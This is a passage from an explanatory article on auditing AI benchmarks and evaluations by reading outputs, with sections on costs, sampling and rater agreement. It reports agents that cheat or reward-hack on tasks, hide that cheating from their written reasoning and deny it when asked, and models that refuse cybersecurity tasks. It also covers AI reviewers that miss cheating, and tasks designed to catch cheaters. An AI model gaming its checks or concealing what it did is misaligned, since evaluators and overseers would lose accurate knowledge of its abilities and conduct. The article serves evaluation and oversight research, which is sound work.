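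The comparison with human patches is not quite fair to the AI. Human developers normally revise their work after feedback from maintainers, while the models had one attempt. A maintainer might also have recognised a human patch that the project had already accepted. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI patches. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so current models may well do better.

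### When the score is too low

Reading transcripts can also reveal that a benchmark understates a model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025). Nine models had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Researchers first read some of the failed attempts at ten of the tasks, then used programs and another language model to measure how common the problems they found were.

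The researchers read the records manually and found that some models had refused to do the task. Others tried for a while and then stopped, claiming the task was impossible or asking the user for help. The researchers also noticed that the models failed in different ways. One wavered between approaches, one repeated the same commands, and two became wordy and incoherent.

One model, which the institute calls B4, repeatedly sent refusals through the tool for submitting answers. It called this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In about 30% of its transcripts it barely engaged with the task, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The benchmark recorded these attempts as ordinary failures, so anyone using the score to judge how dangerous the model might be would have thought it was unable to do tasks that it had refused to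 do.

The study divided the work effectively between people, who noticed the refusals, and a simple text search, which then showed how widespread they were. The manual part was informal, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no fixed procedure for sampling transcripts or recording what they saw. They also started with failures, where they were more likely to find bugs and refusals than undeserved passes.

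Sometimes the fault lies in the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and must follow a written policy. They used results from 13 agents and a demanding measure called pass^5, the estimated chance that an agent will succeed at the same task five times out of five. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, its score for that task is

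C(c, 5) / C(n, 5),

where C(c, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the c successes. The scores are then averaged over all tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would be expected to get only 0.8⁵, or 33%.

The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer conflicted with the airline's policy, so an agent that correctly refused a cancellation would fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. Removing all 25 raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since they were half of the tasks, their own average must have been 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0).

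Removing any set of tasks that agents usually fail would raise the average, so the result depends on whether the tasks really were faulty. An independent check is important because Kirgis and colleagues used very low success rates as a clue when designing their search. A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same benchmark, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25. Removing only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged would still produce most of the increase, giving an average between 33% and 35%.

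Coding benchmarks can have the same problem. OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular fix can reject other valid solutions. To look for such cases, METR had the maintainers in its study review patches that had failed the tests. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues, so on these three projects wrongful rejections were much less common than undeserved passes.

### What AI reviewers miss

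Agent transcripts are far longer than the sentences and short answers that people inspect in other fields. Most of those in the UK AISI study had between 100 and 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words. Reading only a small random sample is likely to miss rare cheating. At CAISI's rate of 0.3% for Cybench, a sample of 100 transcripts would contain no successful cheating about three times in four. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then having people remove the false alarms.

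This only helps if the AI reviewers flag the right transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred transcripts by hand and found that their reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The average transcript in their study had 111 messages. They added a program that searches for suspicious commands and queries, had the AI reviewer reconsider its findings in light of what the program found, and asked a person to settle the remaining disagreements. This process can still miss a shortcut that neither the reviewer nor the program recognises. It can also miss one that the program flags but the reviewer wrongly dismisses, because the person normally saw only cases that were still in dispute.

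Using two different methods gives some idea of what each misses. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a check on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method looked for unusually high scores, and the other was an AI reviewer. Both found the same two cases of cheating, the AI reviewer found two more, and the score check found one more. If the methods miss cases independently of each other, the total can be estimated as

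cases found by the AI reviewer × cases found by the score check / cases found by both = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6.

That would mean one case escaped both methods. The numbers are far too small for a reliable estimate, and the true total would be higher if some kinds of cheating are hard for both methods to detect. But each method missed cases the other caught. Both also produced many false alarms, so METR had to review the flagged runs by hand.

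METR (2025) later released MALT, a collection of transcripts for testing AI reviewers. Contractors and staff checked 2,690 runs by hand. METR believed another 8,229 runs to be harmless but did not check them thoroughly, and it estimates that 6% of them, or nearly 500, have the wrong label.

AI reviewers in the τ-Bench study performed better on the narrower question of whether the task itself was at fault, given the policy, the stored answer and the transcript of a failed attempt. Compared with the researchers' manual verdicts, GPT-5 missed two of the 25 faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one and wrongly flagged nine. The two sets of verdicts are not fully independent, because the researchers did their manual check after seeing an initial set of AI verdicts. They may therefore have found it harder to notice a fault that every AI reviewer had missed.

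Kirgis and colleagues also address the objection that someone must evaluate the AI reviewers too. They argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task. That is plausible for known shortcuts, but the reviewer's instructions won't describe a new kind of shortcut. CAISI's "other" category allows for new kinds, although the reviewer has no examples of what to look for.

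Models may also leave less evidence. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that UK AISI tested for cheating in a 2026 study tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI defines cheating more broadly than CAISI does, as any out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to reach a goal through a shortcut (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026), so failed attempts count. CyberScoop reports that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Reviewers therefore have to judge what the models did, because searching for confessions will miss cases.

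UK AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in them undetected. Reading more transcripts can't fully confirm this, because readers would mistake any cheating they failed to recognise for an honest run. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect. It would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

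One way around the problem is to design tasks whose results show whether an agent cheated. ImpossibleBench gives agents programming problems with one wrong value in the tests, so every correct solution fails a test. An honest agent fails that test or reports the fault, so an agent that passes every test must have cheated. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used these problems in experiments with 20,111 agents, too many for anyone to check by reading. Stein and colleagues used ImpossibleBench transcripts to test AI reviewers because the correct verdicts are known. Meerkat, which compares transcripts with one another, was somewhat better at locating the cheating than a reviewer that judged each transcript separately.

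Tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat measure how readily a model takes that opportunity, but they cannot show whether a pass on an ordinary benchmark was honest. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities in ten categories of task, found that cheating is common among current agents. It warns that a low score means only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities.

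## What an inspection costs and how far its verdict can be trusted

The cost of close reading depends mainly on how long each output is and how much the reader has to record. For machine translation, Freitag and colleagues cite an estimate of about one US dollar per segment for three annotators, though they warn that the cost varies a lot. The estimate comes from the guidelines for MQM, the error-marking framework they used. At $20 an hour, a dollar pays for one minute of each annotator's time, which is enough for a short sentence but little else.

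*MQM-Chat* (2024), which adapted the framework to translated conversations, reports that annotation took three to five minutes for a short chat and five to eight for a long one, at $18 to $22 an hour. The annotators in *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023) earned an average of $0.80 each per segment, although they mainly labeled omissions in texts whose errors others had already marked.

Inspecting literary translations takes much longer. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (Karpinska and Iyyer, 2023) compared four machine translations of each of 180 paragraphs from novels. Annotation and analysis took about 350 hours, or nearly two hours per original paragraph. The researchers paid translators $955 at roughly $12 an hour, which covers only about 80 hours. They must therefore have done most of the work themselves, including Karpinska's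 annotation of several language pairs. A budget that lists only payments to readers can leave out most of the work.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts an average of $31 an hour to compare long reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. It took 90 minutes when the experts also flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage and checked five to eight claims per report against the cited evidence. By contrast, in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) paid about $0.15 per summary for crowd workers' ratings.

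These rates give the following budgets, with $20 an hour assumed for the chats:

| Task | 200 outputs | 2,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers rate a short summary | $30 | $300 |
| Three professionals mark errors in a translated segment | $200 | $2,000 |
| One annotator marks errors in a long translated chat | 17–27 hours, $330–530 | 170–270 hours, $3,300–5,300 |
| One expert ranks research reports in threes | 50–56 hours, about $1,600 | 500–560 hours, about $16,000 |
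| One expert also checks the reports against set criteria | 100 hours, $3,100 | 1,000 hours, $31,000 |

Measuring agreement requires a second reader, which doubles the figures in the last three rows. Training and discussion take additional time. In Wu and Arase's simplification study, the sessions in which seven annotators settled their labels would have taken 420 person-hours if everyone attended. One person would need a few weeks to read 200 reports and about half a year to read 2,000.

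### How many outputs to read

The number of ratings needed depends on the question. Freitag and colleagues resampled their data to find the smallest study that would still closely reproduce their ranking of ten translations (an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9). With one rating per segment, they needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At a third of a dollar per rating, evaluating ten systems would cost about $3,200 and $12,400, respectively.

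Finding out whether a fault occurs at all usually takes far less reading. Suppose that a fault affects a share p of a system's outputs. A randomly chosen output is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen outputs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of outputs with the fault | 50 read | 200 read | 2,000 read |
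|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 86% |

A sample of 200 outputs will nearly always reveal a common pattern, such as stitching clauses together, but will usually miss one that occurs once in a thousand.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the frequency of faults when a reader finds none in n outputs. At 95% confidence, the limit is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If a reader finds no faults in 200 outputs, the limit is 1.5%, which would still allow 150 faulty outputs in a test set of 10,000. After 2,000 clean outputs, the limit is 0.15%.

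These figures hold only if the reader recognises the fault every time. If the reader catches only a share r of faulty outputs, the chance of finding one drops to 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ and the upper limit rises to about 3/(rn). In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists marked errors in English-to-Russian translations, and one expert's marks covered only about 65% of the serious errors another had marked. With r = 0.65, finding no faults in 200 outputs gives an upper limit of 2.3%.

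The formulas also assume independent outputs. Machine translation systems tend to have trouble with the same documents, so 200 segments from ten documents contain less information than 200 from many. With a fixed budget of 900 ratings, Freitag and colleagues got more accurate scores by rating only three consecutive sentences per document and covering more documents.

### Which outputs to read

An inspector can often find faults faster by starting with the lowest scores. Chaganty and colleagues published counts that show how much faster. Crowd workers judged 1,455 answers to questions, and the researchers scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-L). For 2,000 summaries, they compared how much editing a worker thought necessary with a score for similarity to the reference. The table splits each set at a score of 0.5.

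| Share of outputs that were faulty | Low scores only | All outputs | High scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged wrong | 29% (336 of 1,151) | 24% (355 of 1,455) | 6% (19 of 304) |
| Summaries that needed heavy editing | 48% (272 of 562) | 32% (632 of 2,000) | 25% (360 of 1,438) |

Reading 100 low-scoring answers would turn up about 29 wrong ones, compared with 24 in a random sample. The advantage is larger for the summaries, and it might be larger still among the very lowest scores.

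However, the faults most relevant to gaming are in the high-scoring group, because the metric rewarded those bad outputs. One question asked at what stage of pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move. Two systems answered "37 to 41 weeks" and received a perfect score, since the reference contained the same mistake. An inspector who reads only the lowest-scoring outputs will miss such cases.

An inspector can find these cases more directly by picking outputs that one metric scores highly and another scores badly, or that score well although raters disliked them. Such disagreements are the fastest way to find faults that a metric rewards, while reading low-scoring outputs is faster for faults that it penalises. When comparing two systems, the inspector can also save time by skipping inputs on which both produced the same output, since identical outputs can't explain a difference in their scores.

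An inspector can directly estimate how common a fault is only from a random sample. If 10% of 200 random outputs are faulty, the margin of error is about four percentage points. With a targeted sample, the inspector must draw randomly within each group, include every group and weight the results by group size. Low-scoring answers made up 79% of Chaganty's set and high-scoring ones 21%. If an inspector read 100 answers from each group and found 29 wrong in the low-scoring group and 6 in the high-scoring one, the estimate would be 0.79 × 29% + 0.21 × 6%, or about 24%, which matches the true share. Weighting cannot correct a sample like Puzikov's, which contained only the lowest-scoring outputs.

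### Measuring agreement

Two readers who label most outputs "sound" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of outputs on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In this invented example, two readers check the same 200 outputs:

| | B: faulty | B: sound | Total |
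|---|---|---|---|
| **A: faulty** | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| **A: sound** | 25 | 140 | 165 |
| **Total** | 45 | 155 | 200 |

The readers agree on 160 of the 200 outputs, so p_o is 0.80. Reader A calls 17.5% of the outputs faulty and reader B 22.5%, so p_e = 0.175 × 0.225 + 0.825 × 0.775, or about 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If both readers had called half of the outputs faulty and still agreed on 80%, kappa would have been 0.60. Kappa depends partly on how common the fault is, so a low value for a rare fault need not mean that the readers were careless.

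Trained professionals agree only moderately when they mark translation errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports pairwise agreement of 0.584 from English to German and 0.412 from Chinese to English, citing a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues. It doesn't name the coefficient, so the figures may not be kappa. In Freitag's study, the strictest German rater gave 45% more error points per segment than the most lenient, and the strictest English rater gave 79% more, though part of this may come from the different documents they read. These differences hardly affected the ranking, because each rater marked all ten translations of a document.

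Popov and colleagues compared the errors that three experts marked in 600 translations. The overlap between one expert's marks and another's had an F1 of only 45.5 out of 100, yet the experts agreed 75% of the time on which of two translations was better. An inspection can therefore be more reliable as a comparison of systems than as a list of the errors in a particular sentence.

Training affected how many errors readers found. When shown two translations side by side, native Russian speakers with advanced English but no translation training marked 39% of the errors the experts had marked. They marked 32% when shown one translation at a time. The annotators in the official WMT evaluation marked only 12%. About 62% of their marks matched an expert's, so they mainly missed errors rather than inventing them. A combination of language models was competitive, reaching an F1 of 52.1 against the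 experts' marks at about a twentieth of the cost.

Agreement also depends on what the readers compare. Hwang's experts chose the better of two research reports or called a tie, and they gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs. Agreement was substantially higher when the researchers looked only at three systems of clearly different quality. Ties also lowered agreement. Hwang and colleagues report 82.9% agreement if a pair earns half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other prefers a report. But even half credit for every disagreement would raise 55% to only 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from some other calculation.

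### Noise or different standards

Readers may disagree because some of them overlooked something or because they want different things from a text. Averaging over more readers reduces the effect of oversights, but if readers hold different standards, the average can be a verdict that none of them would defend.

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts with at least five years' experience scored about 300 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was often near zero. For ideas in language technology, alpha was 0.06 for how specific an idea was and −0.23 for whether anyone needed the product, but 0.48 for market size.

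The researchers argue that each expert had their own consistent standard. Their best evidence is that language models predicted an expert's scores more accurately after seeing that expert's earlier scores than after seeing other experts' scores. If the disagreement were random, it would not matter whose scores the models saw. But the models may have learned only that some experts are stricter, and experts can differ in strictness while sharing the same idea of quality.

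Hirota and colleagues also point out that the experts agreed better on which ideas were above average than on exact scores. They measured this by dividing the number of ideas both experts rated above average by the number at least one of them did. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about a third on this measure, so the higher figures are less impressive than they look next to alpha.

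Hwang's study shows more directly that experts can value different things. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. When experts differ like this, reporting results for each criterion is more informative than asking for a single preference.

Researchers can investigate why annotators disagree by having them review earlier marks. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes two independent rounds in which different annotators mark the same segment, which measures disagreement but not its cause. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators instead reviewed marks made earlier by themselves, a colleague or software. If a translator accepts an error they hadn't marked, they probably overlooked it the first time, but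 if they reject it, they probably apply a different standard. However, a tired translator may accept whatever marks are already on the screen.

A more concrete task can also reduce disagreement. When Chaganty's crowd workers rated the overall quality of summaries, their ratings of the same summary varied as much as the average ratings of different summaries (a variance of 0.28 for each). When the workers instead corrected the text and the researchers measured how much they changed, the variance was 0.07 between workers and 0.18 between summaries. Corrections cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for ratings.

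The useful question about benchmark gaming is often factual, such as whether a clause is missing, and disagreement about that is mostly noise. Whether the omission matters depends on the standard applied, so researchers have to name the intended reader before they can call a verdict on it wrong.

### Repeating an evaluation

Even when one group of readers agrees, another group may reach a different result. *Reproducing a Manual Evaluation of the Simplicity of Text Simplification System Outputs* (Popović, Castilho and colleagues, 2022) repeated a 2017 study with three new evaluators who, like the original ones, were non-native speakers of English. They judged the same 70 sentences from nine systems on a scale from −2 (much more difficult than the original sentence) to +2 (much simpler).

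In the repetition, six versions of a new neural system again scored above three older systems, and the two sets of system scores had a correlation of 0.766 (the abstract gives 0.776, but the published scores yield the lower figure). Finer results changed. In the original study, using BLEU to choose among candidate outputs seemed to double one version's simplicity score, from 0.46 to 0.92, and put that version in first place. In the repetition, the same method raised the score only from 0.33 to 0.34. Someone relying on the first evaluation would have concluded that selecting outputs with BLEU made them much simpler for readers.

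Agreement was also lower, with a kappa of 0.40 instead of 0.66. Both kappas are weighted so that a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Two of the new evaluators had never judged simplifications and needed extra instructions, which may explain part of the drop. Popović and colleagues couldn't investigate further because the original researchers hadn't published the scores for individual sentences, and those who replied to questions didn't know the missing details. Popović and colleagues suspect that researchers often leave out such details because honestly describing an imperfect evaluation may earn a paper worse reviews.

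### Bias in the reader

A reader who knows which system wrote a text may judge doubtful cases by what they expect of that system. Freitag and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the systems' names and showing documents and translations to each rater in a different random order. They also mixed in human translations as a control. If raters had marked as many errors in these as in the machine translations, the error counts would have been weak evidence about the machines. Even with the names hidden, an experienced reader may recognise a system by its style.

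Looking for a suspected fault creates a different bias. Someone who expects over-deletion may start to see it in perfectly good summaries. Researchers can measure this by mixing in outputs they know to be sound, and some with planted faults. Let f be the share of sound outputs that the reader wrongly flags and r the share of planted faults that the reader catches. If the true frequency of the fault is p, the reader will flag a share q = rp + f(1 − p) of the ordinary outputs, which gives

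p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Suppose a reader flags 12% of a system's outputs, 8% of sound outputs, and 65% of outputs with planted faults. The estimated frequency of the fault is then (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.65 − 0.08), or about 7%. If the reader had also flagged 12% of the sound outputs, there would be no evidence of the fault. The correction works only if the planted faults are about as hard to notice as real ones.

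Other checks focus on the readers' skill. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* required annotators to score at least 95% on a 100-example exam. Another professional later relabelled a random 10% of the data without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels matched almost completely (0.97 on the measure used). The narrow task of labelling omissions probably made agreement easier.

Readers can also mislead themselves by inventing categories after seeing the outputs. With 20 types of fault and two equally good systems, the chance that at least one type shows a difference significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the types are independent. A reader who notices that difference and builds the analysis around it will report a pattern that doesn't exist. It is safer to develop the categories on a pilot sample, fix them, and then count faults in fresh outputs. Freitag and colleagues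 ran a pilot and added a category for hopelessly garbled segments before the main study. A fixed list can still miss faults, as Wu and Arase's did by leaving out omissions, so an "other" category is useful for finding what to add to the next list.

Writing the criteria down does not ensure that readers apply them. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to describe how they assigned scores, then tried to make a language model imitate each expert. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about their background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that criteria they write down afterwards may be rationalisations. The result might also reflect the limits of the small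 model or of the method used to adapt it.

When a study publishes every annotation, as Freitag and colleagues did, others can recount the faults under different categories. Such care seems uncommon. Zhou and colleagues surveyed practitioners. Among those who regularly read outputs by hand, 30% of the academics and 47% of the rest also regularly used a formal method. Only a few described their method, such as a labelling scheme or a rule for choosing outputs. The sample leaned towards researchers and may not represent the whole field.

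### Combining a few human judgements with many scores

Reading 200 outputs carefully and scoring thousands automatically need not be separate evaluations. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine the two to estimate how much better one system is than another. For each input, they take the difference between the two systems' human scores, H, and the difference between their metric scores, M. Their estimate is

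λ × (average M on the inputs without human scores) + average of (H − λM) on the inputs with human scores.

The factor λ controls how much the metric influences the estimate. Suppose readers prefer system A by an average of 2.0 points on 200 inputs. A's lead on the metric is 5.0 points on those inputs but only 3.5 on 2,000 others, so the 200 inputs were apparently unusually favourable to A. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 × 3.5 + (2.0 − 0.4 × 5.0), or 1.4 points instead of 2.0.

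For a fixed λ, this estimate is unbiased even if the metric is not, because the human scores correct the metric's average error. As long as the inputs for human reading are a random sample, a system that has learned to exploit the metric does not inflate the estimate, though the metric then saves less human annotation. With many more automatic scores than human ones, the share of annotation saved is about the square of the correlation between H and M, so a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9% and one of 0.7 saves about 49%.

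Gao and colleagues ran tests on translation data using GEMBA, a language model prompted to score translations. The 95% intervals based only on GEMBA's scores were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA's scores with human scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those based on human scores alone.

Earlier results were less encouraging. Chaganty and colleagues used a similar method and saved only 7–13% of the human judgements. The metrics were weak, with a correlation of 0.31 for one question-answering system, and the crowd workers' disagreement limited what even a better metric could have achieved. If γ is the variance between workers divided by the variance between outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgement, the number of judgements falls by a factor of

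(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ).

With γ = 1, as for overall summary quality, even a perfect metric would only halve the number of judgements.

Gao and colleagues do not model disagreement between annotators separately, and they tested the method only on machine translation. They also estimate λ from the same human scores they use for the intervals, which can make the intervals too narrow. With few human scores, their standard significance test can produce too many false positives. They offer a permutation test as an alternative, but it requires symmetrically distributed score differences.

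The method also assumes the human scores are correct. If readers accept fabricated quotations, its estimate will be more precise but still too high. Because it estimates an average, it can't reveal a kind of fault that nobody has looked for, so someone still has to read the outputs to find one.
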